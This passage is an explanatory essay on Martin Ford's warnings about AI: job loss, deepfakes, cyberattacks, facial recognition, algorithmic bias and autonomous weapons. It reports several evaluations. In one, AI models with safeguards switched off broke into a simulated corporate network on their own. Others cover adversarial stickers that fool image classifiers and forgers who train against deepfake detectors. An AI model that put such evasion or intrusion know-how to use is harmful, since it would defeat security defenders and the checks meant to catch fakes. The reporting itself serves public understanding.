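# Martin Ford on the dangers of AI: deepfakes, cyberattacks, surveillance, bias, autonomous weapons and superintelligence

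## Who Martin Ford is and how his book frames AI's dangers

Martin Ford is an American futurist and author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), robots and their effects on work and society. His fourth book, *Rule of the Robots: How Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything*, came out in September 2021. He welcomes AI as a tool for science and medicine but warns of lost jobs, forged video and audio, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, biased decisions by algorithms, and weapons that pick their own targets. He also worries about machines that outthink humanity, but sees them as a problem for later.

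According to the biography on his website, Ford studied computer engineering at the University of Michigan, took a graduate business degree and founded a software development firm in Silicon Valley. The novelist Calum Chace, who recommends Ford on Five Books' *Rise of the Robots* page, says Ford noticed how quickly the computers he worked with were improving, began to wonder whether they would take over people's jobs, and decided they would. His first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), argued that because most people get their spending money from wages, an economy that automates away its jobs also loses its customers.

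*Rise of the Robots* (2015) brought the same worry to a much larger public. It became a New York Times bestseller and won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business book of the year. The Los Angeles Times review, *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* (2015), contrasted its thesis with the past two centuries. Technology has created more jobs than it destroyed ever since the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed machines, but Ford claims that this time might be different. A revised edition appeared on June 2, 2026. Ford explains in his announcement, *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, that he updated the book to cover newer robots and generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images).

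Ford published *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a collection of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, between his two robot books. The interviewees included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who developed many of the techniques behind current AI, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his book on superintelligence. Ford asked all of them about jobs, the path to human-level AI and risk. His introduction already contains much of the 2021 book's framing. He likens AI to electricity, discusses cyberattacks, bias and autonomous weapons, and only then turns to the fear of losing control of a very intelligent machine, which he calls "much more futuristic and speculative."

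### The comparison with electricity

Ford compares AI to electricity because he expects it to end up everywhere. Garbarino (2022), in *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, says the book's central argument, made in its sixth chapter, is that AI is a general-purpose technology that will spread into every part of the economy and society. Asked about the comparison on FUTURES Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, Ford gave the example of a power cut, which affects everyone at once. He thinks AI will someday have the same reach. In *Futurist Martin Ford on the Danger of AI*, he told Future of Business and Tech that nobody would ask which industry depends most on electricity, and that asking this about AI will seem just as odd in ten or twenty years.

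In this comparison, cloud computing, which lets companies rent computing power over the internet, corresponds to the power lines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to sell AI this way, and Ford told the podcast that their competition pushes the price down. They also build tools that let a business use AI without employing someone with a doctorate in computer science.

According to a review on the website of the IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, Ford admits that his comparison of AI to electricity fails in one respect. He grants that people everywhere regard electricity as a force for good, and that nobody can say the same of algorithms able to invade our privacy, take our jobs, put us in prison, launch weapons at us or arm cyber-terrorists. Electricity also runs arms factories, but the machine plugged into it determines what the current does. AI itself supplies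 some of the skill, such as recognizing a face or imitating a voice, that a person who means harm may have lacked.

Most of the book's dangers follow from this. If a capability is cheap and general enough for every business, people with bad intentions can use it too. In an interview for the Irish Times article *Artificial intelligence*, Ford said he expects convincing forgeries from political operatives, foreign governments or even a teenager out for mischief, and warned that small groups with little money could get hold of automated weapons. Dependence on AI creates another danger. Ford told the podcast that attackers will have more to break as more critical systems run on AI with no person watching. A society that relies on AI as it relies on the power grid has to worry about outages, including deliberate ones.

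In his review *Rule of the Robots* (2021), Brian Clegg objects to comparing AI to electricity because electricity can power anything, while AI only manipulates information. He suggests the electric motor or the silicon chip as a fairer comparison, and adds that AI itself needs electricity to run. Clegg has a point about the grander claims for AI, but his objection does little to lessen the dangers, because faking a politician's voice, finding one face in a crowd and searching a network for weak spots are all ways of manipulating information.

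### What Ford meant by AI in 2021

When Ford calls AI a general-purpose technology, he means that the same technique works on many problems, though each system it produces handles only the one it was built for. He calls such systems narrow AI, and he told FUTURES Podcast that no other kind of AI existed in 2021.

The technique is deep learning, which Ford describes in the glossary to his interview book as machine learning with artificial neural networks of many layers, software that very roughly imitates the neurons of a brain. To teach a network to recognize dogs, engineers give it many thousands of photographs labeled "Dog" or "No Dog." A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers and adjusts the network's internal settings, and with repetition the answers get closer to the labels. Because nobody writes down rules for what a dog looks like, a network's makers often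 cannot explain how it reached a conclusion, which matters a good deal when the network is judging people. Neural networks date back at least to the 1950s, but they needed faster computers and more data to take off. That happened in 2012, when a team of Hinton's students won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

Ford gives an example of how narrow such a system could be. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, had built a network that played Atari video games better than people do. Researchers at Vicarious, a small robotics company, tested it on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When they shifted the paddle up the screen by a few pixels, the system's play collapsed, and only retraining from scratch would have restored it. Ford concludes that the network had no concept of a paddle as an object that can move. Researchers call this weakness brittleness.

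Ford calls what such systems lacked artificial general intelligence (AGI). His glossary defines it as a true thinking machine, roughly the same as human-level AI, and gives HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an example. A superintelligence is a machine whose general intellectual ability exceeds that of any human. Ford thinks it would probably follow soon after AGI, either because hardware keeps improving or because the machine designs smarter versions of itself, each of which could design the next. In 2021 he thought both were at least decades away.

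The book predates ChatGPT by more than a year. Ford wrote that scaling, or building ever larger networks and training them on ever more data, was "beginning to sputter out" as a source of progress. He cited Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, who had said in 2019 that nobody could afford experiments costing nine or ten figures. Ford also doubted that bigger networks would ever understand objects as humans do without more fundamental innovations. Companies found the money and kept scaling, and a chatbot that drafts contracts, translates and writes computer code is hard to describe as "narrow." His account of the technology has dated more than his account of the dangers, because none of the near-term dangers requires a machine that thinks like a person.

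### The near-term dangers

Ford considers six harms already present or a few years off: automation that destroys jobs and widens inequality, fabricated media that deceive voters, attacks on computer networks, surveillance, bias in automated decisions, and autonomous weapons.

Ford has written most about jobs. Asked in OODA Loop's *What If You Could Know What The Designers Of Our AI-Enabled Future Think?* about the greatest peril from AI, he first named job destruction and the inequality it would bring, then hacking and weapons. He considers an occupation at risk if its work is routine and predictable. The Irish Times reports his estimate that up to half of the US workforce may do such work and that tens of millions of jobs could go. Office workers may be hit sooner than manual workers, because software can do office work, while manual work requires an expensive robot. Some jobs would survive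 in a worse form. Ford told the podcast that a skilled middle-class job can become a minimum-wage one once a machine supplies the skill.

The standard objection comes from farming. As Garbarino recounts, about half of American workers were in agriculture in the late 1800s and between 1 and 2 percent are today, yet factories and then services took in the people displaced by tractors and harvesters. Ford replies that AI is different, relying largely on the comparison with electricity. Tractors changed only farming, but if AI enters every industry at around the same time, it is harder to see which one would employ the people it displaces. He also doubts that many truck drivers will retrain as robotics engineers. As a remedy, he favors a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

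This remains a forecast, and the early evidence was mixed. Clegg thought Ford a little too pessimistic, because automation had so far tended to shift and expand work. Garbarino wrote as if diagnostic software were already eliminating radiologists, but Nature's notice of the book, reproduced on Hachette UK's *Rule of the Robots* page, cites a 2016 forecast that AI would overtake radiologists within five years and notes that this had not happened. Ford was still writing about jobs in August 2026, when he published an article in In These Times, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, on the disruption he expects in virtually every profession. An interview from the same month, *Rise of the Robots* (2026), adds a condition missing from that headline, that AI won't take most jobs until models can learn while doing them.

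The other dangers differ in whether anyone intends the harm. Someone who forges a candidate's voice before an election, breaks into a utility's network or sends armed drones at a crowd is trying to do harm, and AI makes the attempt cheaper. With surveillance and biased decisions, the system may be doing what its owner bought it to do. Facial recognition identifies people, as the police force that installed it wanted. An employer may be satisfied with a program that sorts résumés even though it has learned from prejudiced data to mark people down for their race or gender. Job loss is similar, since the employer meant to save on wages.

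The remedy depends on whether AI is being misused or used as designed. Ford wants better defensive tools against forgers and hackers, but those tools don't help a job applicant rejected by a program, who needs someone to audit it or a law that limits its use. Weapons fit this division badly because the victims may suffer the same harm whether an army uses an autonomous drone as designed or a terrorist modifies a commercial one.

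### Star Trek or The Matrix

Ford ends the book with two futures from science fiction. In the *Star Trek* future, technology has produced material abundance, ended poverty, cured most diseases and repaired the environment. People no longer need traditional jobs, and they spend their time on rewarding work, their families or their communities.

The other future is *The Matrix*. Ford fears that people with no path to a decent life will choose to drop out of the real world into virtual reality, video games or drugs. He told FUTURES Podcast that he does not mean intelligent machines enslaving humanity inside a simulated world, as in the film, though Garbarino's review describes the scenario in those terms. Ford's version requires inequality and very good entertainment but not superintelligence, so it follows from his argument about jobs far more than from his warnings about weapons or forgeries.

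Ford told The Irish Times that "the more dystopian outcome is the default, if we don't intervene." He expects the world to land somewhere between the two, and calls himself an optimist, partly because the idea of a basic income had gained ground in American politics. On Garbarino's reading, the outcome depends on who gets the proceeds from AI. By some estimates, AI will add $13 to $16 trillion to world output by 2030, and Ford worries that the richest people and companies will take most of it.

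### How reviewers received the book

Reviews were mostly favorable, and several critics preferred the book's more measured parts. Clegg, who gave it four stars, disliked the opening, which makes large claims for AI, but liked Ford's discussion of China, the misuse of AI and the difficulties of self-driving cars. Irish Tech News' *Rule of the Robots, by Martin Ford, reviewed* singled out the third chapter, which counters hype, and New York Journal of Books' *Rule of the Robots* review called the book "sobering and realistic." Garbarino recommended it to readers at every level but wanted more advice on which jobs to pursue.

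Clegg also thought Ford wasn't critical enough of the technology. The book discusses brittleness but leaves out catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs loses that ability when it is trained on chairs and tables. The experts quoted by the publisher were more positive. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, found the book balanced and well informed, and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute and Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, also praised it. Ford had interviewed all three in 2018.

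## Deepfakes and cyberattacks

Ford expects attackers to stay ahead of defenders in both forgery and hacking. A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or audio clip of something nobody said or did. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who, around 2017, posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces pasted in. Ford worries at least as much about political deepfakes as about pornographic ones.

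### Three forgeries

Ford told FUTURES Podcast that the book gives the example of someone trying to disrupt or steal an election by making a politician "literally say anything that they wanted" shortly before the vote. The forger needs a sample of the politician's voice, cloning software and somewhere to post the result. Samples are easy to find because politicians often speak in public, and about 30 seconds of speech is enough, according to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. The clip goes viral, and the denial reaches fewer people or fails to convince them. The timing is difficult, because reporters can trace a clip posted weeks ahead, while most voters may never hear one posted the night before the vote.

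Ford's second example is a fake video of police brutality, which he told The Irish Times a foreign intelligence agency might make to set off unrest in the United States. Real videos of this kind have led to protests almost immediately, and Ford thinks the country's history of racial injustice makes it especially vulnerable. The agency would have to fake more than a voice, because the video has to show several people in a believable place. People could expose the fake by asking about the victim, since a real killing leaves a body, a grieving family and usually other people's phone footage, but a crowd could gather before anyone asked.

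The third target is a private person, whose career and personal life a fake could destroy. A forger with a grudge needs only a few photographs from social media. The attack is also much less likely to fail, because the victim has no press office and no reporters investigating the video. A humiliating video can do harm even when viewers suspect that it is fake.

### How a network learns to forge

When Ford was writing, the best-known way to make fake faces was the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One of them, the generator G, takes a string of random numbers z and turns it into a picture, G(z). The other, the discriminator D, receives a mixture of these pictures and genuine photographs x, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Both networks then adjust their settings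 according to a single formula, written out in *Associative Adversarial Networks* (2016):

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for the average over many samples. The first term rises toward zero as the discriminator scores real photographs closer to 1, and the second does so as it scores fakes closer to 0. The discriminator therefore adjusts to raise the total, while the generator adjusts to lower it. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing pictures that the discriminator scores as real.

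Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the total is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. The generator then improves until its fakes score 0.6, and the total falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. The discriminator trains again and finds a new giveaway, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal case, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, the contest ends when the fakes follow the same statistical pattern as the real photographs and the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time. The proof that training reaches this point assumes that each network can change its behavior freely, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains. Engineers can only adjust a network's internal settings, so the guarantee doesn't hold in practice.

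A good detector can train a better forger because it supplies directions as well as a verdict. Backpropagation works back through the discriminator to the picture and shows which changes to the pixels would have raised the score. If the discriminator has learned that fake faces often wear mismatched earrings, the generator's next adjustments will tend to make the earrings match. A forger with a copy of somebody's detection software can use it the same way, or can simply make a hundred fakes and post the one that passes. (A discriminator can also be too good for training. If it rejects every fake with near certainty, small improvements hardly change its score and the generator learns very little, so engineers often give the generator a different formula.)

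Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. During training, the software gradually turns each picture into visual noise, and the model learns to reverse the process. Because the pictures have captions, the trained model can start from noise and produce what a written prompt describes. Other systems make video from text, put one person's face on another's body, or alter a real speaker's mouth to match new audio. Diffusion models don't train against an opponent as GANs do, so the arms race is no longer part of the method, but users can still test the results against a detector.

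### Do forgers keep the edge?

Ford told The Irish Times that companies such as Sensity sell software to detect deepfakes, but he expects a race like the one between virus writers and security firms, in which the malicious side tends to stay slightly ahead. The early history of detection supports his view. At a 2019 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research said that people in deepfake videos had been found the year before to blink rarely, and he predicted that developers would fix this now that they knew. Delip Rao of the AI Foundation reported that his team's detector did worse on compressed pictures, because compression leaves marks similar to a GAN's, and most of what people see online is compressed.

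Rao's team could adapt a detector to a new kind of image or forgery with as few as a dozen new examples. Defenders could therefore catch up quickly, though a forgery released two days before an election might still mislead voters before then.

Even a detector that always kept up with new deepfakes could flag more real videos than fakes, because real videos are so much more common. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake videos, and it checks a million videos of which 1,000 are fake, it catches 950 fakes and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 real videos, or 49,950. Fewer than one in fifty of the 50,900 flagged videos is fake, so a platform that deleted them all would mostly be deleting real footage. For even half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

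The same detector is much more useful to a newsroom checking one suspicious clip. If half the clips that reporters submit are fake, 95% of its flags are right. Ford's pessimism therefore fits automatic screening of all uploads better than checking a recording that is already in dispute. The Cairo Review's article makes a similar distinction and warns that a clip may get millions of views before experts have finished checking it.

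The alternative is to prove which recordings are genuine. An industry coalition called C2PA has written a standard under which a camera or an AI service attaches information about a file's origin, hides a watermark in the file, and adds a signature that can identify it if someone removes the rest. This avoids the race to spot flaws in fakes, because a signature doesn't depend on how good fakes look. But Stokes pointed out that if someone steals a signing certificate, its issuer has to revoke it on every camera and send out a new one. Forgers are also unlikely to label their fakes, so the standard helps only if people come to distrust recordings that lack a signature, which for now would mean distrusting nearly all recordings.

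### What happened in elections

Something close to Ford's first scenario happened in Chicago in 2023. A days-old social media account posted a fake recording in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor, seemed to say that in his day a police officer could kill as many as 18 civilians and nobody would mind. Fortune (2023) reported that thousands of people came across it before the account deleted it, and that some believed it, although others quickly debunked it. Vallas lost the runoff in April, but that doesn't show that the recording turned voters against him.

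In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire Democrats got a phone call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to the Cairo Review, the people responsible were Steven Kramer, a political consultant, and Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist who received $150 for making the audio. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month. Ford had been right about how little money and skill a forger would need, although Biden still won the primary.

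That spring, speakers at a London conference warned that such fakes could easily sway enough Americans if their makers targeted a handful of battlegrounds, according to Fortune (2024). Many fakes appeared before the November election. Videos linked to Russia purported to show an election official destroying ballots for Donald Trump, and AI images of Black people embracing Trump drew millions of views. It is hard to say how many votes these fakes changed, and the Cairo Review's article gives no estimate.

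Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give the strongest reason to doubt that deepfakes swayed many voters. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that making something similar to each of the deceptive ones without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. On this view, deceptive content was never in short supply, and people who want to believe something bad about a candidate will accept a crude edit, like the slowed-down video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words.

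This is a good argument about the fakes we know of, but it leaves out any that nobody noticed. A few hundred dollars per fake also adds up to millions for someone who wants ten thousand of them, each for a different town. Still, Ford warned of a single forgery big enough to "shape the arc of history," and nothing in this record comes close to that.

*How dangerous are deepfakes?*, a blog post on Daniel Immerwahr's New Yorker review of the subject, summarizes the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote's argument that people seldom rely on their eyes alone when they judge evidence. He says they also ask where a recording came from, check with others and consider whether they would have heard about the event some other way. Photographers were faking pictures in the 1860s, and societies coped. If he is right, making a fake look more realistic helps its maker less than Ford supposes, because people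 have never judged recordings mainly by how they look.

I expect this to hold better for a president than for a school board candidate, whom few reporters follow. It also assumes that people still agree on whom to ask. Once people know that AI can fake footage, politicians can also dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. A deepfake detector would not have stopped him, because nothing had been forged. Checking the source is still the right response, but it persuades only people who trust whoever does the checking.

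### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Private victims have suffered more. The blog post on Immerwahr's review cites a count of 15,000 deepfake videos, 96% of them pornographic, many with the faces of famous actresses. At the 2019 workshop, Stokes described a case in Australia in which someone took photographs from a private citizen's Facebook page, made lewd fakes and spread them online with personal details. The victim had no real legal recourse and suffered severe harassment online and in person, which got worse when some internet services agreed to remove the pictures. Habgood-Coote's social checking is little help here, because a video can humiliate its victim even when viewers know it is fake.

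Fraud does depend on it, but a thief has to fool only one person, once. That person is often in a hurry and may have no colleague to ask. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) describes ten ways criminals could feasibly use fake audio or video for financial crime. Scammers now commonly use altered videos of celebrities, with cloned voices and matching lip movements. Ford foresaw that "virtually anyone" could become a target, and on the evidence so far, this part of his warning has held up better than his election story, which gets more attention.

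### Persuasion without forgery

AI can also change political opinions by arguing, without any fake evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which people in Britain rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

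*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model instructed to argue for one side persuaded people, while one that only gave information had no measurable effect. The persuasive model's effect was at least as large as those researchers commonly find for campaign advertising.

Ford's worry about AI that deceives voters may prove too narrow if a model can persuade them by argument alone, although a chatbot, unlike a robocall, requires people to have a conversation with it.

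### Cyberattack and defense

Ford worries about critical systems that run unsupervised, and also about the growing number of devices online (the Internet of Things), because each device gives attackers another possible way in. He told FUTURES Podcast that attackers and defenders will both use AI, and that only AI will be able to defend so many connections.

Some attacks on AI systems don't require breaking into them. Ford told The Irish Times about an experiment in which four small black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image recognition system read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver might not notice the stickers. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told the 2019 workshop that it is the counterpart of a deepfake, since it fools machines rather than people. The mathematics is close to that of the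 GAN. Training adjusts the network's settings until it classifies a picture correctly, while an attacker leaves the settings alone and looks for small changes to the picture that make the classification wrong. The stickers might not cause a crash, because a car may also carry a map that shows where the stop signs are.

Ford's forecast has held up best for attacks on ordinary networks, although the warnings came before the evidence. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that AI favors attackers for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted at the time that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since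 September.

Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports details that are less dramatic than Ford's account might suggest. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a quieter tool. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency, the NCSC, had seen. The agency does share Ford's concern about essential services, and its *Cyber chief* announcement warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

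A week later came evidence that AI can do more than repeat old tricks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. In April a model had for the first time beaten one of its easier simulations, of a small and weakly defended network. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have now broken into the harder one without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

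| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, but at around $168 a run, a patient attacker could afford many failed attempts.

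All this supports Ford's claim that attackers have the edge today. I am less sure that it will last, because software flaws can be fixed. A company can use the same AI as attackers to look for holes in its software and close them first, whereas no such fix can stop the public from being fooled by a convincing fake voice. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, but he also says that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the project behind Linux, the operating system on much of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Those fixes protect only the organizations that install them.

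## Surveillance, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons

Ford worries about face recognition partly because it lets someone with a photograph of a stranger identify that person. People can't change their faces the way a company can fix hacked software. Ford's main example is a case in which the police used face recognition successfully.

### Twenty minutes in Indiana

In February 2019, two men got into a fight in an Indiana park. One pulled a gun, shot the other and fled, and a witness filmed it on a phone. As The Irish Times retells the case, the Indiana State Police uploaded the images to a system they were trying out from a company called Clearview AI. It immediately found a social media video of the gunman with his name in the description, and the police solved the crime in 20 minutes. They had never arrested him and he had no driver's license, so searching mugshots and license photographs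 would probably have failed. According to Atlas of Surveillance's *Indiana State Police* page, the force became Clearview's first paying customer and ran more than 5,700 scans.

The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British ruling, describes how Clearview's system works. Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the images, along with each page's address, any caption and the name on the social media profile. Clearview discards pictures without faces. A neural network turns each remaining face into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that pictures of the same person usually lie closer together than pictures of different people. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software computes its vector and returns the nearest images with links to their sources. The web page often gives the person's name, so Clearview doesn't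 need to know it. The scrapers can't open password-protected pages, but some of those run by contractors ignore websites' instructions not to scrape them.

Clearview advertises a collection of more than 70 billion images. A collection that large is more likely to include the suspect, but also a lookalike. If the software confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of 70 billion images would still return about 70 pictures of the wrong people. If the suspect isn't in the collection, the best match is always someone else.

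Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in custody after a mistaken facial recognition match. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, had run fake IDs from a bank fraud case through Clearview, which picked out someone with "similar features" to hers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Police in neighboring Fargo relied on that match in their own case, although Lipps said she had never been to the city. Ratanpal (2026) of MPR News reported that the Fargo police chief apologized in March 2026, a week after his department defended its safeguards.

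CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number could be higher, since few departments keep records of its use, as Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) explains. Many departments forbid arrests based on a match alone, but officers make them anyway, and in one case they ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Requiring officers to find independent evidence would have added very little work to the Indiana investigation and might have kept Lipps out of jail.

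### Who uses Clearview now

Since a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview has sold only to government agencies and their contractors, as Judge Hamilton explains in *In re Clearview AI* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with the company in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page lists stories about the FBI, border officers and Army special forces using its facial recognition software. In December 2025, police in Dallas were considering using it for trespassing and package theft cases. Court records disclosed in summer 2026 showed that federal investigators had used it in undercover surveillance of protests.

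Immigration agents also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that draws on more than 1.2 billion face images in the government's own databases. They have used it on American protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an experimental Clearview tool that, after matching a face, automatically researches the person's background and associates.

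The courts have not stopped any of this. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 for collecting pictures of UK residents. A lower tribunal held that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that in October 2025, ruling that a company can monitor people's behavior even if no human watches them. Clearview then got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In October 2026 it still denied that it monitors anyone, and it argued that an order to delete the data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

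In the United States, a proposed class-action settlement would have given the people in the database the value of a 23% stake in Clearview. Hamilton and two fellow judges threw it out in July 2026 because Illinois residents were to get ten shares each and most other Americans one, and nobody had negotiated for the people getting one. The deal would have put no new limits on how Clearview uses faces, and it would have given the company's victims a financial interest in its success.

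### China's cameras and who buys them

Ford told OODA Loop that China was using face recognition to build a "very Orwellian surveillance state." He expects the Chinese government to track every aspect of people's lives, perhaps so gradually that they won't notice or care. He doubts that the West can keep such technology out entirely.

Watching a whole population used to require a huge number of people, and AI removes much of that need. Weber (2025), in *China’s AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI can make the Communist Party less dependent on police officers. He doesn't think it can make so many people predictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause economic or personal distress.

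Ford concedes to The Irish Times that crime rates collapse under this kind of surveillance. This is a real benefit if the crime is robbery, but an authoritarian government also treats some kinds of protest and worship as crimes, and a system that can find a robber in minutes can find the organizer of a demonstration just as fast. Crime figures also don't count the people the state locks up unjustly. The Indiana case suggests that police can get some of the benefit by searching after a crime instead of following everyone all the time, although Clearview had to collect everyone's photographs first.

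Ford also fears that China will export its world view along with its cameras. There is good evidence for the camera exports. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used data on face recognition deals around the world and found that China was substantially more likely than other countries to export the technology. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Chinese firm Yitu sold face recognition body cameras to police in Malaysia, and that two other Chinese companies built a national surveillance network in Ecuador.

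It is harder to show that the values spread with the technology. A government that buys such a network may already have wanted to watch its citizens, in which case China supplied only the means. China also isn't the only supplier. In June 2026, the US State Department moved to buy Clearview licenses for the police in Colombia, according to Biometric Update.

### What an audit can and can't settle

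On the FUTURES Podcast, Ford gave two examples of algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated decision system systematically treats one group worse than others. He cited résumé software trained on prejudiced data and software used in American criminal justice that has shown racial bias. He proposes audits of such systems, backed by regulation.

An auditor first has to decide what to measure, and cleaner data doesn't make that decision. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica reported that among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white ones. The company behind it replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician,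 showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that both could be right, because of an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that will reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

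The identity follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 60% of the people a program flags reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and the program misses 30% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.3).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
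| Of these, flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

An innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get a bad score as an innocent member of the second, though every record in this example is accurate. If the program flagged only 20% of the first group's innocent members and 60% of its flags were still correct, it would miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes.

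Better data can still help, because the base rates usually come from arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol. But somebody has to choose which error matters most. When the result may be jail, there is a strong case for prioritizing a low false positive rate, since false positives can cost people their freedom needlessly.

Auditors can also miss a bias by testing a system in unrealistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models résumés with names that suggested the applicant's race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. In a bare test, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to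 12% in interview rates appeared despite such instructions. The models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what most people would expect. An audit would have to test the program with the employer's own instructions, and repeat the test when they change.

### Slaughterbots

Face recognition can also be used to aim weapons. In *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film from 2017 by a team led by Stuart Russell, swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. Each drone carries a camera, face recognition software and a small explosive charge, which it detonates at its victim's head. *The serious stuff* (Cobb, 2017) notes that campaigners released the film during a UN meeting on such weapons. In the version Ford described to The Irish Times, hundreds of drones attack the US Capitol and target particular politicians.

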